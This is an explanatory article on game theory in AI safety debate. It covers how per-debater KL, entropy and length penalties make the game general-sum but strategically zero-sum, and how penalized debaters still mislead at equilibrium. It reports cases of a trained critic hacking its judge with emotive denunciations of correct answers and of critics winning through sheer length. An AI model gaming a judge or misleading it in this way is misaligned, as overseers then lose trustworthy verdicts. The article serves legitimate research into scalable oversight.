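# KL penalties and other per-debater reward terms in AI debate: when the game stops being zero-sum, and how far its equilibrium moves from honest play

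## What does zero-sum debate promise, and what is added to the debaters' rewards?

AI safety debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two models argue in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes each model better at winning. Its proponents hope that the best way to win will be to tell the truth and expose the other side's mistakes.

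Much of the theoretical case for AI debate relies on the game being zero-sum: what one debater wins, the other loses. Practical training tends to break this property, because developers usually add terms to a language model's reward that don't depend on the verdict, such as penalties for drifting from the model's original way of writing or for running on too long. Each debater incurs its own penalties, so the two rewards no longer add up to a fixed number. How much of the case for debate still holds is partly a question of game theory and partly an empirical one.

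### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described the game in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see a question and each state an answer, and their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who wins, and each debater tries to maximize its probability of winning. The debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a false one. After training, a user needs only the opening answer.

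Their running example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes two weeks. The judge might never have thought of passports, but can weigh the point once a debater raises it. A full comparison would branch into many other arguments, including ones about beaches, temperatures and Hawaii. The debate follows a single path through these arguments, on the theory that a strong opponent will steer it to the answer's weakest point.

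In the base game, debater A receives a reward u, which is 1 if A wins outright, 0 if B does, and something in between if the judge is divided. B receives 1 - u. For example, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sampled an AI judge eight times per debate and rewarded each debater with its share of the votes, so six votes for A gave A 0.75 and B 0.25. Strictly speaking, this game is constant-sum, since the rewards add to 1 and not to 0. Subtracting a half from each reward makes it zero-sum without changing which options either side prefers, and most authors use the two terms interchangeably.

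### What a zero-sum game guarantees

A strategy assigns a probability to each possible next statement for every transcript a debater might face. A language model's strategy is its output distribution, called a policy in reinforcement learning (π_A and π_B below). A best response is a strategy that earns the highest expected reward against a given opponent. In a Nash equilibrium, each debater's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing alone.

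Zero-sum games have more structure than that. Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, starts from rock-paper-scissors. A player who has to announce a move in advance will lose. A player who has to announce only probabilities can choose one third each, and then no opponent does better than break even. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends this to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves:

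max over π_A of (min over π_B of u) = min over π_B of (max over π_A of u) = v

On the left, A commits to a strategy first and B picks the most damaging reply. On the right, B commits first. The order doesn't change the value. The proof in Roughgarden's lectures writes each debater's problem as a linear program (find the probabilities with the best worst case). The two programs are duals, so their optimal values are equal.

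The common number v is the value of the game. If A plays a strategy that attains it, known as a min-max strategy, A will average at least v against any opponent. B can likewise guarantee an average of at least 1 - v. If the rules treat both sides alike, v is one half.

The equilibria of such a game are exactly the pairs of min-max strategies. If both debaters play min-max strategies, B's strategy limits A to v and A's limits B to 1 - v, so neither can gain by switching. If A's strategy is not min-max, the pair is not an equilibrium, because either A scores less than v and could gain by switching to a strategy that secures v, or B could gain by switching to a reply that pushes A below v. Every equilibrium therefore gives A a score of v and B a score of 1 - v. The equilibria are also interchangeable, meaning that A's strategy from one and B's strategy from another together form an equilibrium.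 A developer whose training run ends at an equilibrium therefore doesn't need to know which one it is to know the score.

This fails outside zero-sum games, as Nash (1950) noted for the payoffs in *Equilibrium points in n-person games*. Two drivers meeting on a road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, so each convention is an equilibrium. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) uses coordination games of this kind to make the general point that both players can choose an equilibrium strategy and still get less than either could have secured alone.

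### Honesty has to come from the judge

The minimax theorem holds for any payoff u, whether or not u rewards truth. If the judge tosses a coin, u averages one half whatever the debaters argue, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, including the honest ones. If the judge always sides with the longer speech, both debaters talk until the limit at equilibrium, and what they say doesn't matter. Both games are zero-sum and have all the properties described above.

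So an honest equilibrium needs an assumption about the judge. Irving and colleagues assumed that in debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". This was their central claim, and they said that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hoped, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in all Nash equilibria. They also proved that optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE (roughly, anything a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time) before a judge who can only do quick computations. But that theorem lets the designer choose the judge to suit the problem. Human judges can't be designed that way, and Irving and colleagues worried that people would keep believing whatever they believed before the debate.

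In a small experiment in *AI safety via debate*, the honest player's success seems to have depended on a detail of the rules. Two players argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, revealing six pixels between them to an image classifier that acted as judge. One player was honest, and the other had to commit to a wrong digit in advance. With moves chosen by an extensive search, the honest player won on 88.9% of images, while the judge's accuracy on random pixels was 59.4%. The liar's wins clustered on a few digits. For example, a 5 passed easily for an 8, probably because players could reveal only pixels with ink in them, so the honest player could not show the judge the blank spots where an 8 would have had strokes.

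Kovařík and Carey (2019) formalized this requirement in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* by calling a debate truth-promoting if every equilibrium ends in a correct answer. In their toy model, the debaters reveal one feature of the world at a time to a judge who updates beliefs perfectly. A debate of N rounds is truth-promoting when the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone. With fewer rounds, the error can be large even though the judge updates perfectly.

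Real judges are less reliable than idealized ones. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), a critic learned to raise its zero-sum reward by denouncing correct solutions in strong, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected those solutions.

### The terms that training adds

The reward a debater actually trains on tends to look more like this:

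R_A = u - τ KL(π_A ‖ ρ) - λ ℓ_A - f_A

R_B = (1 - u) - τ KL(π_B ‖ ρ) - λ ℓ_B - f_B

Here ℓ is the length of what the debater wrote, λ is the penalty per word, and f is a penalty for breaking a formatting rule. Each added term, including the KL term, is a regularizer, meaning it scores the debater's own behaviour rather than the verdict.

The reference policy ρ is a fixed model, usually the one training started from. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the debater's policy has moved away from it:

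KL(π ‖ ρ) = sum over replies y of π(y) ln[π(y)/ρ(y)]

The KL divergence compares how likely a reply is under the trained policy and under the reference. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, taken over replies drawn from the trained policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient τ is the amount of reward a debater loses per nat.

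Say the reference model opens a critique in one of three ways. It concedes with probability 0.5, attacks a specific step with probability 0.3, and quibbles about wording with probability 0.2. After some training the probabilities are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Then

KL = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) = -0.161 + 0.593 + 0 = 0.432 nats

At τ = 0.1 this reduces the critic's reward by 0.043, so the new habit is worthwhile only if it wins about four more debates in every hundred. If a critic instead learned to produce, every time, a string to which the reference model gave a probability of one in a million, the divergence would be ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. The penalty would be 1.38, which is more than a certain win is worth. The penalty is therefore small when the critic shifts probability among things the reference model already does, but very large when it routinely does something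 the reference model almost never does.

Trainers cannot sum over every possible reply, so they estimate the divergence from samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual method, which is to subtract the log-probability under the reference from the log-probability under the trained policy for each token (a word or word fragment) that the model produced. The penalty applies to every token, while the main reward normally arrives once, at the end.

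Some training recipes also pay an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how spread out a policy is, H(π) = -sum of π(y) ln π(y), and the bonus adds τ H(π) to the reward. This is a KL penalty under another name. With n possible replies, the uniform policy gives each a probability of 1/n, and

KL(π ‖ uniform) = sum of π(y) ln[n π(y)] = ln n - H(π)

so a bonus of τ H(π) equals the constant τ ln n minus τ KL(π ‖ uniform). The critic above has an entropy of 0.802 nats, ln 3 is 1.099, and its divergence from the uniform policy is the difference, 0.297. There is a catch with text. If the trainer pays the bonus token by token, the "constant" accrues once per token, with n the size of the vocabulary, and longer replies collect more of it. The bonus is then a pull towards uniform randomness plus a payment for length.

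The reasons for adding a KL penalty come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots on a learned model of human ratings. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most current implementations include one, and that over-optimized models tend to produce repeated text, sudden switches of language, and fluent mathematics with wildly wrong answers. The reference policy already writes decent prose, and the penalty preserves this by keeping the trained model close to it.

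The penalty also helps keep the scoring accurate. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) justify their penalty in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* by noting that a learned preference model may be more accurate on replies similar to the reference policy's. The same reasoning applies to a debate judge, because developers have most reason to trust its verdicts on familiar kinds of arguments.

However, the KL penalty also preserves the reference policy's faults. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that if the reference sometimes produces bad outputs, the optimal policy under a KL penalty does too, and making those outputs less likely means giving up some reward. The penalty isn't always useful in practice, either. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model that writes code for graphics processors, reports that with a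 coefficient of 0.001, used to counter unstable training, the reward leveled off. Clipping large gradient updates gave better results.

An entropy bonus encourages exploration. A debater that settles early on one style of argument stops sampling the others, so training never tests whether they would have won.

Length penalties are meant to stop critics from winning by writing more. In preliminary runs without word limits, Kenton and colleagues saw the critic's output grow until the critic won on almost all prompts, because the judge favored long critiques. They then set limits of between 50 and 150 words and penalized critics in proportion to the excess. Format rules mostly help software separate the hidden section, where the same team's debaters reason before they speak, from the part the judge may see. A debater that got the markup wrong received -1 in place of its whole reward.

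### Adding the two rewards

In the base game the rewards sum to 1. With the extra terms,

R_A + R_B = 1 - τ [KL(π_A ‖ ρ) + KL(π_B ‖ ρ)] - λ (ℓ_A + ℓ_B) - (f_A + f_B)

The verdict has cancelled out, and what is left varies with how both debaters write. Take τ = 0.1, λ = 0.001 per word, no formatting errors, and some invented verdicts:

| What the debaters do | u | R_A | R_B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
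| Both stay at the reference and write 100 words | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| A drifts by 1 nat and writes 150 words | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Both drift by 1 nat and write 150 words | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Both debaters are better off in the first row than in the last, which cannot happen in a constant-sum game. The altered game is therefore general-sum, and the minimax theorem does not apply to R_A and R_B as they stand. Without a new argument, we can't assume a single value, a guaranteed minimum payoff or interchangeable equilibria. In a single exchange at least, however, each debater's penalties depend only on how that debater writes, so the change in the sum may not matter.

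## Does penalizing a debater's own behaviour end the zero-sum game?

A one-shot debate, where each debater writes a single statement without seeing the other's, remains equivalent to a zero-sum game when debaters are penalized for their own behaviour. The rewards no longer add up to a constant, but each debater still ranks its own options exactly as it would in a particular zero-sum game, so the two games have the same equilibria. However, a debater's equilibrium strategy in the penalized game may do badly against an opponent who isn't penalized.

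### Why the opponent's penalty drops out

Write c_A(π_A) for everything debater A pays under the added terms, and c_B(π_B) for everything B pays. These penalties are separable, meaning that each depends only on the strategy of the debater who pays it. The rewards are then

R_A = u(π_A, π_B) - c_A(π_A)

R_B = 1 - u(π_A, π_B) - c_B(π_B)

This is the own-penalty form of the game. Now suppose the trainer also credits each debater with whatever its opponent pays:

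Z_A = u(π_A, π_B) - c_A(π_A) + c_B(π_B)

Z_B = 1 - u(π_A, π_B) - c_B(π_B) + c_A(π_A)

These rewards add up to 1 whatever the debaters do, so this is the zero-sum form. To see whether the credit changes A's incentives, hold B's strategy fixed and compare two strategies that A might use, π and π':

Z_A(π, π_B) - Z_A(π', π_B)

= [u(π, π_B) - c_A(π) + c_B(π_B)] - [u(π', π_B) - c_A(π') + c_B(π_B)]

= [u(π, π_B) - c_A(π)] - [u(π', π_B) - c_A(π')]

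= R_A(π, π_B) - R_A(π', π_B)

The credit c_B(π_B) depends only on B's strategy, so it appears in both brackets and cancels. A therefore gains exactly as much by switching from π' to π in one form as in the other, and a best response in one form is also a best response in the other. The same steps work for B. Since an equilibrium is a pair of best responses to each other, the two forms have the same equilibria.

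People usually leave out the argument because it is old and short. Heyman and Gupta could not find a proof for games with finitely many options in the literature, so they wrote one out in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games* (2019).

The proof holds even if c_A and c_B differ, because the opponent's term still cancels. For example, A's penalty might be 0.05 per nat of KL divergence and B's 0.2. The debaters might also have different reference policies, or A might be penalized for divergence and B for length.

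The trainer can even weight the verdict differently for each side. If B's reward is 2(1 - u) - c_B, dividing it by two leaves B's preferences unchanged and gives (1 - u) - c_B/2. Doubling the verdict's weight for B therefore has the same effect as halving B's penalties, because only the size of a penalty relative to the verdict's weight matters.

### The same game in two papers

Munos and colleagues define their regularized game in the zero-sum form. They train a language model to write replies that a preference model rates above any rival's, so the preference corresponds to the judge's verdict in debate. The learner's payoff is this preference minus τ times its own KL divergence plus τ times the rival's.

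Because the resulting game is constant-sum, they can use Maurice Sion's 1958 extension of von Neumann's minimax theorem. They need the extension because the original requires payoffs that are linear in each side's probabilities, and a KL divergence is not. Sion's theorem covers payoffs that are concave in the strategy of the player who wants them high and convex in the strategy of the player who wants them low. The verdict is linear in each strategy, so it meets both conditions. Subtracting A's divergence keeps the payoff concave in A's strategy, and adding B's keeps it convex in B's.

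The proof that the equilibrium is unique, however, switches to the own-penalty form. The stated justification is that the two sides' regularized preferences add up to 1. That shows the game is constant-sum, but the cancellation above is the reason the rival's penalty can be dropped.

The proof compares each player's marginal incentives at two pairs of strategies. The verdict terms cancel because one side's gain is the other's loss. This leaves -τ times a sum of KL divergences between the two pairs, which is negative unless the pairs are identical. A 1965 theorem by J. B. Rosen then rules out a second equilibrium. If the players have different coefficients, each divergence is multiplied by the corresponding player's coefficient, and the total is still negative as long as both coefficients are positive.

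The training rule also shows that the choice of form matters little. In the update, the learner's reward is the preference minus one half, minus τ times the log-ratio of the learner's own policy to the reference. The update omits the rival's KL term, which is in the definition of the game. That term would multiply a quantity that averages to zero over the learner's replies, so including it would only add noise to the training signal.

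Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the own-penalty form in *Nash CoT*. Their method asks a language model to answer a reasoning problem both in an assigned role, such as a mathematician, and without one, and favours answers on which the two agree. They copy the zero-sum regularized preference from Munos and colleagues, but then define each player's payoff as its preference minus its own KL penalty. They don't mention the difference, but it doesn't change the equilibria.

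Two other steps in *Nash CoT* would be harder to carry over to debate training. In the appendix, the reference policy is one of the two players, so that player's divergence is zero and only the model in the assigned role is penalized. Since both models are frozen, this is an extreme case of unequal penalties. But if the reference were an opponent still in training, B's penalty would be KL(π_B ‖ π_A), which depends on both players' strategies and so is no longer separable. Adding that amount to A's reward would give A a reason to move away from B.

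Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a unique equilibrium requires the two players to have the same strategy. They seem to misread the uniqueness proof, where the condition for equality compares two candidate equilibria, not the two players. Debaters with different roles, references or coefficients can have a unique equilibrium in which they behave differently.

### Strategically zero-sum games

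Moulin and Vial (1978) studied games like this in *Strategically zero-sum games*. They introduced a class of games that have the incentives of a zero-sum game but not necessarily its payoffs. A game belongs to the class if there is a zero-sum game in which each player ranks their own strategies the same way as in the original game, whatever the opponent does.

Suppose a mediator draws a recommendation for each player from a joint distribution, so that their choices can be correlated. Moulin and Vial showed that the strategically zero-sum games are exactly those in which no such scheme can improve on a completely mixed equilibrium, one in which both players use all their options with positive probability.

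Authors define strategic equivalence between games differently. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (Heyman and Gupta, 2019) compares several definitions. A loose one requires only that players rank their non-randomized strategies the same way in both games against each non-randomized strategy of the opponent. Another requires that players have the same best responses to randomized strategies. Moulin and Vial's still stricter definition requires that the whole ranking of randomized strategies stay the same. The two forms of the debate game meet even this definition, because every difference between two of a debater's payoffs is the same in both.

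Moulin and Vial also proved that, outside some degenerate cases, the only changes that preserve every ranking are multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding amounts that depend only on the opponent's choice.

This leads to a test for games with finitely many options. It uses a table of A's rewards, with a row for each statement A could make and a column for each statement B could make, and a matching table of B's rewards. The game is strategically zero-sum if, when the two tables are added together, each entry is a number that depends only on its row plus a number that depends only on its column. A debate with length penalties passes because the verdicts add up to 1, A's penalty depends only on the row, and B's penalty depends only on the column.

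If the verdict carries different weights for the two debaters, we must multiply one table by a positive number γ before adding the two. Heyman and Gupta's algorithm finds γ if it exists. It deals separately with degenerate games, in which one player's ranking never depends on what the other does.

They illustrate the test with a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

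| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | -1, 9 | 6, 13 | 2, 5 |
| Paper | 1, -1 | 8, 3 | -2, 7 |
| Scissors | -3, 14 | 10, 6 | 0, 10 |

The game passes the test with γ = 2, even though the two players' payoffs add up to anything from 0 to 19, depending on the cell. Doubling the row player's payoffs before adding gives 7, 25, 9 in the top row, 1, 19, 3 in the middle row, and 8, 26, 10 in the bottom row. The middle row is the top row minus 6, and the bottom row is the top row plus 1. The equilibrium is the familiar one, with each player choosing each move a third of the time.

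A table that passes has rank at most 2, where the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. This is because each row is the same list of column numbers plus a constant, so every row can be built from that list and a row of ones. But a table with rank 2 can still fail. Suppose the two drivers from the previous section each get 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they crash. The combined table has 2 in two opposite corners and 0 in the others. Its rank is 2, but the two diagonals of a row-plus-column table must have equal sums, and here they are 4 and 0. Multiplying one driver's payoffs by a positive number can't make the sums equal, so the game is not strategically zero-sum.

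The test needs some care when the penalty is a KL divergence, because that penalty can't be written into the table. A length penalty can, since the expected length of a randomized strategy is the average of the lengths of its possible statements. Divergence doesn't average this way. Suppose the reference policy picks between two statements with equal probability. A debater who always makes the same statement, whichever of the two it is, has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference. A debater who tosses a fair coin between them has a divergence of zero. A table with one entry per pair of statements can't represent this difference. The cancellation proof still works because it compares whole strategies rather than individual statements.

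Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, use a more general setting that allows continuous strategy sets, so each probability distribution can count as a single strategy. They call a payoff term non-strategic if it doesn't depend on the player's own choice, and a game zero-sum equivalent if it is the sum of a zero-sum game and non-strategic terms.

One of their examples, a contest, is close to a penalized debate. Rivals exert effort to win a prize, their probabilities of winning add up to 1, and each has its own effort deducted from its payoff, possibly at a different rate. With two players and a prize of 1, the first player's payoff in the equivalent zero-sum game is its probability of winning, minus a half, minus its own deduction, plus its rival's deduction, which is Z_A apart from the constant.

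In the simplest contest, a player's probability of winning is its share of the total effort, and each unit of its own effort lowers its payoff, by k_1 for player 1 and k_2 for player 2. Solving Hwang and Rey-Bellet's first-order conditions gives player 1 a winning probability of k_2/(k_1 + k_2). A player who loses half as much payoff per unit of effort as its rival therefore wins two thirds of the time. The game is still zero-sum equivalent, but it favours that player. By analogy, a debater with a smaller penalty coefficient than its opponent might win more often because it is freer to change how it argues, whether or not it has the better case.

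Strictly competitive games are a narrower class that is easy to confuse with this one. In these games, whenever both players change their strategies, either both payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved that every such game is a zero-sum game with its payoffs rescaled and shifted, which others had often claimed without proof.

Penalized debate doesn't belong to this narrower class. In the earlier table of invented verdicts, each debater's reward fell from 0.40 to 0.25 when both drifted and wrote more. But an equilibrium depends only on what each debater could gain by changing its own behaviour alone, and those gains are the same as in the zero-sum form. The game is therefore strategically zero-sum, even though its rewards are general-sum.

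### The lost guarantee

The equivalence restores some of the zero-sum properties that the previous section put in doubt. In *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*, Heyman and Gupta note that the equilibria of a strategically zero-sum game are interchangeable, as in a zero-sum game.

In the own-penalty form, a debater's payoff can differ between equilibria. Let V be the value of the zero-sum form, which A earns at every equilibrium of that form. The own-penalty form doesn't credit A for B's penalties, so A earns V - c_B(π_B) instead. If B has two equilibrium strategies with different penalties, A's payoff depends on which one B uses.

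A positive KL coefficient for each debater avoids this problem by making the equilibrium unique, but the problem can arise with length penalties alone. In that case, both debaters always like some equilibrium at least as well as any other. It pairs A's equilibrium strategy with the smallest length penalty and B's equilibrium strategy with the smallest length penalty. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016) report in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* that Moulin and Vial proved every strategically zero-sum game has such an equilibrium.

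For debate, the more serious loss is the guarantee against an arbitrary opponent. A small example is enough to show it. Suppose A can make a slick argument with a hidden flaw, x1, or a careful one, x2. At the same time B writes either a short general critique, y1, or a detailed one, y2, that would expose the flaw. A's probabilities of winning are:

| | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

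With no penalties, A should play x2, which wins half the time whatever B does. If A played x1 with some probability p, its worst-case chance of winning would fall to 0.5 - 0.3p. So the value of the game is 0.5, and x2 is the min-max strategy.

Now suppose B loses 0.5 of reward for writing y2, perhaps because y2 is long or because the reference model rarely writes similar text. Against x1, B earns 0.4 with y1 and 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3 with y2. Against x2, B earns 0.5 with y1 and 0 with y2. B therefore always writes y1. Knowing this, A switches to the slick argument, x1, and wins 60% of the time. This pair of choices is the only equilibrium.

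A's own reward has not changed, but the penalty on B has removed the threat that kept A careful. If A then meets an opponent who isn't penalized for y2, such as a person or a model trained without the penalty, its chance of winning drops to 0.2, when it could have guaranteed itself 0.5.

The game nevertheless passes the matrix test. The combined rewards are 1 in the first column and 0.5 in the second, whichever argument A makes. In the zero-sum form, where A receives B's penalty as a credit, its payoffs are:

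| | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The min-max strategy is x1, which secures 0.6 against every opponent. But against y2, A gets 0.2 from the judge and 0.5 from the penalty on B. Someone who wants to know whether A's answer can survive criticism cares only about the 0.2.

The same thing holds in general. If π_A* is A's equilibrium strategy, the minimax theorem applied to the zero-sum form says that Z_A is at least V against every π_B. Moving the penalties to the other side gives

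u(π_A*, π_B) ≥ V + c_A(π_A*) - c_B(π_B)

So A's guaranteed share of the verdict shrinks as the opponent moves toward behaviour that was penalized more heavily in training. Suppose the two debaters have symmetric roles and equal coefficients of τ = 0.1, so that V is one half. Against an opponent 2 nats from the reference policy, A is guaranteed at least 0.3 plus its own training penalty. Against an opponent that always produces the earlier one-in-a-million string, which has a training penalty of 1.38, the bound falls below zero. A may still win that debate, but the bound no longer guarantees it any share of the verdict.

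In a zero-sum game, a player's safety level (the most it can guarantee itself whatever its opponent does) equals both its equilibrium payoff and what it would get by announcing a strategy first. Leonardos and Melolidakis show that these quantities can differ in strategically zero-sum games. In the example above, under the own-penalty form, A's safety level is 0.5 and its equilibrium payoff is 0.6, but its equilibrium strategy guarantees only 0.2.

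They also show that two games can be equivalent when both players move at once but differ when one player commits to a strategy first. In their example, each player has two options, and the games differ only in that the second player's second option gives the first player an extra 8 in one of them. If both players move at once, the extra 8 doesn't change the only equilibrium, which pays both players 3. If the first player announces a randomized strategy before the second player moves, the first player can get 3 without the bonus, but with it can get 9⅓ by steering the second player towards the option that carries the bonus.

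If one debater speaks first, crediting it with its opponent's penalties could have a similar effect, since it could then gain reward by provoking replies that incur large penalties. The proof that the two forms are equivalent therefore depends on both debaters writing at the same time, and it does not automatically extend to a debate with several turns.

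## What do debaters play at equilibrium under entropy and KL terms?

In a one-shot debate with KL penalties, each debater's equilibrium strategy is its reference policy, reweighted towards the replies that do better with the judge. The coefficient τ determines how strong the reweighting is. Even if honest replies always do better, the misleading replies that the reference model sometimes gives become rarer but never disappear, so a penalized debater will still mislead some of the time.

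### The best response to a fixed opponent

Hold B's strategy fixed, and let q(y) be the average share of the verdict that A gets by making statement y. A chooses π to maximize

sum of π(y) q(y) - τ KL(π ‖ ρ)

The solution is

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(q(y)/τ) / Z

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) exp(q(y)/τ) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, take logarithms to get q(y) = τ ln[π*(y)/ρ(y)] + τ ln Z, and substitute that into A's objective. It becomes

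τ ln Z - τ KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on what A does. The second is zero if A plays π* and negative otherwise, so π* is A's only best response. If the reference policy gives every reply positive probability, π* does too. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this property to rule out a collapse onto a few outputs.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) recommend reading it that way in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference policy is the prior, exp(q/τ) is the likelihood, and the trained policy is the posterior.

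Suppose each debater can be honest or misleading, and honesty gains 0.1 whatever the opponent does. A's share of the verdict is then:

| | B honest | B misleading |
|---|---|---|
| A honest | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| A misleading | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Without penalties, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to be honest all the time. Now give both a reference policy that is honest 20% of the time. The odds of honesty under the best response are

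(0.2/0.8) × exp(0.1/τ)

With the same judge, the debater is less likely to be honest as τ rises. At τ = 0.01 the exponential is about 22,000, and the debater is honest with probability 0.9998. At τ = 0.05 the exponential is 7.4, which gives odds of 1.85 and a probability of 0.65. At τ = 0.2 the probability is 0.29, not much higher than at the start of training.

To get 95% honesty, the odds have to be 19. That requires exp(0.1/τ) = 76, so τ = 0.1/ln 76, or about 0.023. In general,

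τ = (gain from honesty) / ln(target odds / reference odds)

The required τ depends on the reference only through a logarithm, so a much worse starting model lowers it only modestly. If the reference were honest 1% of the time, τ would have to be 0.013. The judge matters more. If honesty gained 0.01 instead of 0.1, τ would have to be ten times smaller, at 0.0023.

In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) study the same dependence by trying to infer players' payoffs from their behaviour. Under an entropy bonus, strong incentives with a large coefficient produce exactly the same behaviour as weak incentives with a small one. In the honesty example, we can't use win rates to tell how honest the debaters are, because both are equally honest at equilibrium and each wins half the time, whether they are honest in 29% of debates or in 99.98%.

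### Quantal response equilibrium

At equilibrium, both debaters must be playing this kind of best response at once:

π_A(x) is proportional to ρ_A(x) exp(q_A(x)/τ)

π_B(y) is proportional to ρ_B(y) exp(q_B(y)/τ)

Here q_A depends on π_B and q_B depends on π_A. A pair of strategies that satisfies both conditions is a quantal response equilibrium, or QRE. In the honesty example, we can solve for each debater's strategy separately, because honesty has the same advantage over dishonesty whatever the opponent plays. The advantage of one option over the other is fixed in this way in any constant-sum game with two options and symmetric roles.

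In the previous section's example, A chooses between a careful argument and a slick one. The careful argument wins half the time, while the slick one wins 60% of the time against a general critique and 20% against a detailed one. Suppose a KL penalty of τ = 0.05 on each debater replaces the special penalty for detailed critiques, A's reference policy is slick half the time, and B's writes a detailed critique 10% of the time. B gains more from detailed critiques when A is slick more often, but A gains less from being slick when B writes more of them. At equilibrium, A is slick 23% of the time and B writes detailed critiques 40% of the time. The slick argument's expected reward from the judge is then 0.062 lower than the careful one's, but A still uses it because giving it up entirely would increase A's KL penalty by more than it would gain from the judge.

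The concept was originally a model of human error. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces it to mathematical psychologists such as Thurstone and Luce, who worked on experiments where people compared the intensity of two lights or two sounds. People's choices tracked the difference in intensity, but were somewhat random when the difference was small. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) applied this idea to games, with players who choose better options more often, but not always, and expect other players to do the same. In the "logit" version, the probability of an option is proportional to an exponential of its expected payoff, which is the formula above with a uniform reference. A follow-up, *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), covers games played in turns.

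Goeree and colleagues illustrate the theory's purpose with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always earns more by defecting. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues, mutual cooperation paid each player 8 and mutual defection 3.5, while a lone defector got 10 and a lone cooperator got nothing. In the Nash equilibrium, nobody cooperates, but 20 to 25% of players cooperated in the later rounds. With 1/τ set to 0.4, the logit QRE has a cooperation rate of about 22%.

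One way to derive the logit rule is to suppose that players see each payoff with a random error from the bell-like Gumbel distribution and pick whichever option looks best. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, note that in a zero-sum game this amounts to giving both players an entropy bonus. The equations are the same, but the laboratory subject makes mistakes, while the penalized debater is maximizing its actual reward, and its optimal policy includes an occasional misleading statement.

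*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) uses the name QRE for the KL version too. In terms of noisy choice, a KL penalty adds a fixed bias of τ ln ρ(y) to the apparent payoff of each reply. In 2008, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok objected that QRE could fit any behaviour in any game. Goeree and colleagues answer that this is true only if the errors can differ systematically between options, which applied work normally rules out. A non-uniform reference introduces such differences, which revives the objection. For any τ and any pair of strategies that give every reply some probability, some choice of references makes the pair an equilibrium. At τ = 0.05, for example, a reference that is honest 72% of the time would give 95% honesty. The objection has less force in debate training, because developers know the reference and don't have to infer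 it from the result.

### Why there is only one equilibrium

The base game can have many equilibria. In the slick-and-careful game without penalties, A always makes the careful argument at equilibrium. B then gets one half whatever it writes, so it is willing to write detailed critiques with any probability. A probability of 25% is enough to deter A from being slick, so every probability from 25% to 100% gives a different equilibrium.

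When each debater has a positive τ, the one-shot game has exactly one equilibrium. Cen and colleagues attribute this to the entropy terms, which, like KL penalties, make A's payoff in the zero-sum form strictly concave in A's strategy and strictly convex in B's.

The facts already established also imply that the penalized game has at most one equilibrium. Suppose it had two, (π_A, π_B) and (π_A′, π_B′). Because the game is strategically zero-sum, its equilibria are interchangeable, so (π_A′, π_B) is also an equilibrium. Then π_A and π_A′ are both best responses to π_B. But a debater with a KL penalty has only one best response, so π_A = π_A′. The same argument shows that π_B = π_B′.

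The proof needs opposed interests as well as the penalty. Suppose the two drivers, who each get 1 for keeping to the same side, also get an entropy bonus with weight τ. If τ is at least 0.5, the only equilibrium is for both to choose sides at random. Below 0.5 there are three equilibria: mostly left, mostly right, and random. So in cooperative games, a regularizer has to be strong enough before it leaves only one equilibrium. In the experiments in *DICE* (2026), language models that had to coordinate kept switching between equilibria without a regularizer and settled down with one.

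### Which equilibrium remains as the penalty vanishes

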